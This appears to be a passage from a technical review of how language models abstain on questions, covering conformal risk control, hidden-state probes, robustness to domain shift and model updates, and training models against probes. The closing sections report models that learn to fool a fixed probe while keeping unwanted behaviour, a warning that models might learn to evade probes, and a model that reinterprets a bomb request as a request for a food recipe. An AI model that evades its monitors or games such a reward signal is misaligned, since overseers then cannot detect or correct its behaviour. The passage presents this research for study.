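With 399 calibration questions and a limit of 6.5%, the system may answer up to 25 of them wrongly, since (25 + 1)/(399 + 1) is exactly 6.5%. The 1 added to the number of wrong answers allows for an error on the next question. It matters most for small samples. With a limit of 5% and fewer than 19 calibration questions, no threshold qualifies and the system always abstains.

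The guarantee is that at most a share α of questions will receive a wrong answer, on average over calibration sets and new questions. It holds however poor the model or the score is, though a poor score leads to more abstention. But it requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, as random draws from the same pool are.

This version limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which never falls as the threshold loosens. Users may care more about the share of given answers that are wrong, which can rise or fall. In the five-question example, it falls from 33% to 25%. A developer who takes the loosest threshold that looks acceptable may therefore pick one that looks acceptable only by chance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which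 an earlier method of this kind exceeds its limit.

The paper's own method starts from a threshold already found to be safe on separate data and loosens it only by a limited number of steps. The method can be very cautious. Suppose the starting threshold accepts 60% of answers, 7% of those are wrong, and the limit is 10%. With 999 calibration questions, the less cautious of the paper's two formulas lets the threshold move past only 17 more of those questions.

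Any method must abstain on some questions to reduce a model's error rate μ to a lower target α among the answers it gives. Kotte gives the minimum share of abstentions as (μ − α)/(1 − α), when each answer is either right or wrong. In the example of 1,000 questions, μ is 0.24, so reducing errors to 5% of given answers requires abstaining on at least 0.19/0.95, or 20%, of questions. The system can meet the target with 200 abstentions only if they all replace wrong answers, which leaves 40 wrong answers out of 800.

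### Tests on language models

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applied conformal risk control to maths problems. Chen and Li first trained Qwen3 8B to finish its reasoning within a fixed number of tokens. Their abstention score uses the average probability of the least probable 10% of tokens in the model's final explanation and answer. On the harder of two problem sets, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, wrong answers fell from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, below the target of 6.5%.

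Correct answers also fell, from about 29% of problems to 17%. The system now answered only 22% of the problems, and about a quarter of those answers were still wrong. On the other set, the system answered 7.1% of problems incorrectly, slightly over the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average and not for every calibration set.

Hidden states can supply the score instead. In Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, the score combines token probabilities with measures of how much each layer's MLP changes the hidden state and turns it in a new direction. The idea is that stored knowledge, if the model has any, should visibly alter the hidden state. The user chooses what share of questions to answer, and the method gives a lower bound on how many of those answers will be correct:

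correct share of answers = (share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered

If the model would get 60% of all questions right, answers half of them and keeps three quarters of its correct answers, its accuracy on the questions it answers is 0.75 × 0.6/0.5, or 90%. The proof assumes that accuracy on the calibration sample equals the true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate for any one sample.

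Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct. With Gemma 3 4B, the score predicted correctness better than eight alternatives on every dataset. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.86, against 0.70 for the next best method, but on common-sense questions it was only 0.72 against 0.71. The method learned from 80% of each dataset, while alternatives such as semantic entropy need no labels, so labels may explain part of its advantage.

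Both of these methods were calibrated on the same kind of question they were tested on. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) also reports tests in which the system was calibrated on one academic subject and tested on another. Its score gives equal weight to Kim and colleagues' layer-by-layer measure of information and to how often an answer recurs among up to 50 samples. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining, and a set counts as an error if it contains no correct answer. When the subject changed, the error rate averaged 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for a method that uses only the model's outputs, and the sets were smaller. Using hidden states therefore made the system somewhat more robust to a change of subject, but the paper does not claim that the guarantee still holds after such a change.

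These studies measure errors on questions with reference answers. None of them calibrates a probe for unanswerable questions, so it is unknown how well such a probe would work under a conformal guarantee.

### Changing questions and disputed labels

Lavi et al. and Kamiński et al. found that the best threshold differs between datasets, so conformal calibration can't make a fixed threshold work across them. Conformal risk control is a more careful way to reset the threshold, but it needs labelled examples from the new dataset. Chen and Li suggest a few hundred for each new domain.

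Calibrating on a mixture of domains does not protect every domain either. If half of the questions are maths problems and half are about passages, and the error rates are 1% and 9% respectively, the average meets a 5% limit even though the error rate on passage questions is nearly twice that limit.

The guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines models that were calibrated while answering alone and then shown other models' answers. It finds that when the others all give the same wrong answer, the model often abandons its own correct one. A system that adds retrieved documents or a new prompt after calibration could have the same problem.

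Any guarantee also depends on accurate grading. If graders accept wrong answers on 2% of questions, a nominal error limit of 5% permits up to 7%. Xu and colleagues rely on three models, including GPT-5.1, to judge correctness, so their bound applies to errors as judged by those models. For unanswerable questions, the labels are also in doubt. Wrong labels caused about a quarter of the detector errors that Lavi and colleagues examined. Where answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, as in SelfAware, a gate may pass calibration by recognising the source rather than by detecting whether the question is answerable.

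### Access and model updates

Only someone who can run a model's weights can read its hidden states, so a closed model's provider could build a probe but its customers could not. All the hidden-state scores in the calibration tests above come from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Customers of a closed model can still use Chen and Li's score if the provider returns token probabilities. They could also read the hidden states of a small open model instead, as Chen and colleagues did for retrieved passages, though with little gain.

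A probe also depends on the exact version of the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect four properties, such as harmful requests and personal information, then updated the models and retested the probes. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

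A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in recall at the low false-alarm rates where a gate has to operate. For probes that detected high-stakes situations, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The information was usually still present in a shifted form, and new probes recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also corrected for the shift without labelled examples, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The four properties did not include answerability, so the size of the effect for it is unknown. Repairing the probe would not restore a conformal guarantee, because the updated model may make different errors, so the developer would have to calibrate again.

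### Training against a probe

Developers could also use a probe during training, by penalising the model for answering when the probe classifies the question as unanswerable from the model's hidden states. The model could avoid the penalty by abstaining, or by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects unanswerable questions.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probes as the only signal of the desired behaviour. When a probe stayed fixed, the models learned to score well on it but kept much of the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers repeatedly refitted the probe as the model changed, behaviour improved. A new probe trained afterwards could still detect the targeted property about as well as one trained on the original model.

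Ordinary training on outputs may damage an internal signal more than training with a probe does. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B to prefer the less toxic of two replies, as judged by either a probe or a text classifier. With the probe as judge, toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes still detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.93. With the classifier, toxic replies fell to 11%, but new probes reached an AUROC of only 0.77. These figures come from one training run of a small model.

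*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to abstention. Probes flagged claims that Gemma 3 12B had probably invented, and the model then had to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. These reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote. After training, the reward probes worked just as well on the trained model's own hidden states.

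The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model's unaided writing. Most of the rest came from flagging and correcting claims as the model wrote, even though the detector caught only 56% of the invented ones. The model made about as many claims per reply as before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Prasad and colleagues warn that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

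None of these experiments used a probe for unanswerable questions. In one, a model trained against refitted harmfulness probes gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, on the grounds that "bomb" can mean a delicious dish. A model trained against an answerability probe might similarly replace an unanswerable question with one it can answer, instead of abstaining.
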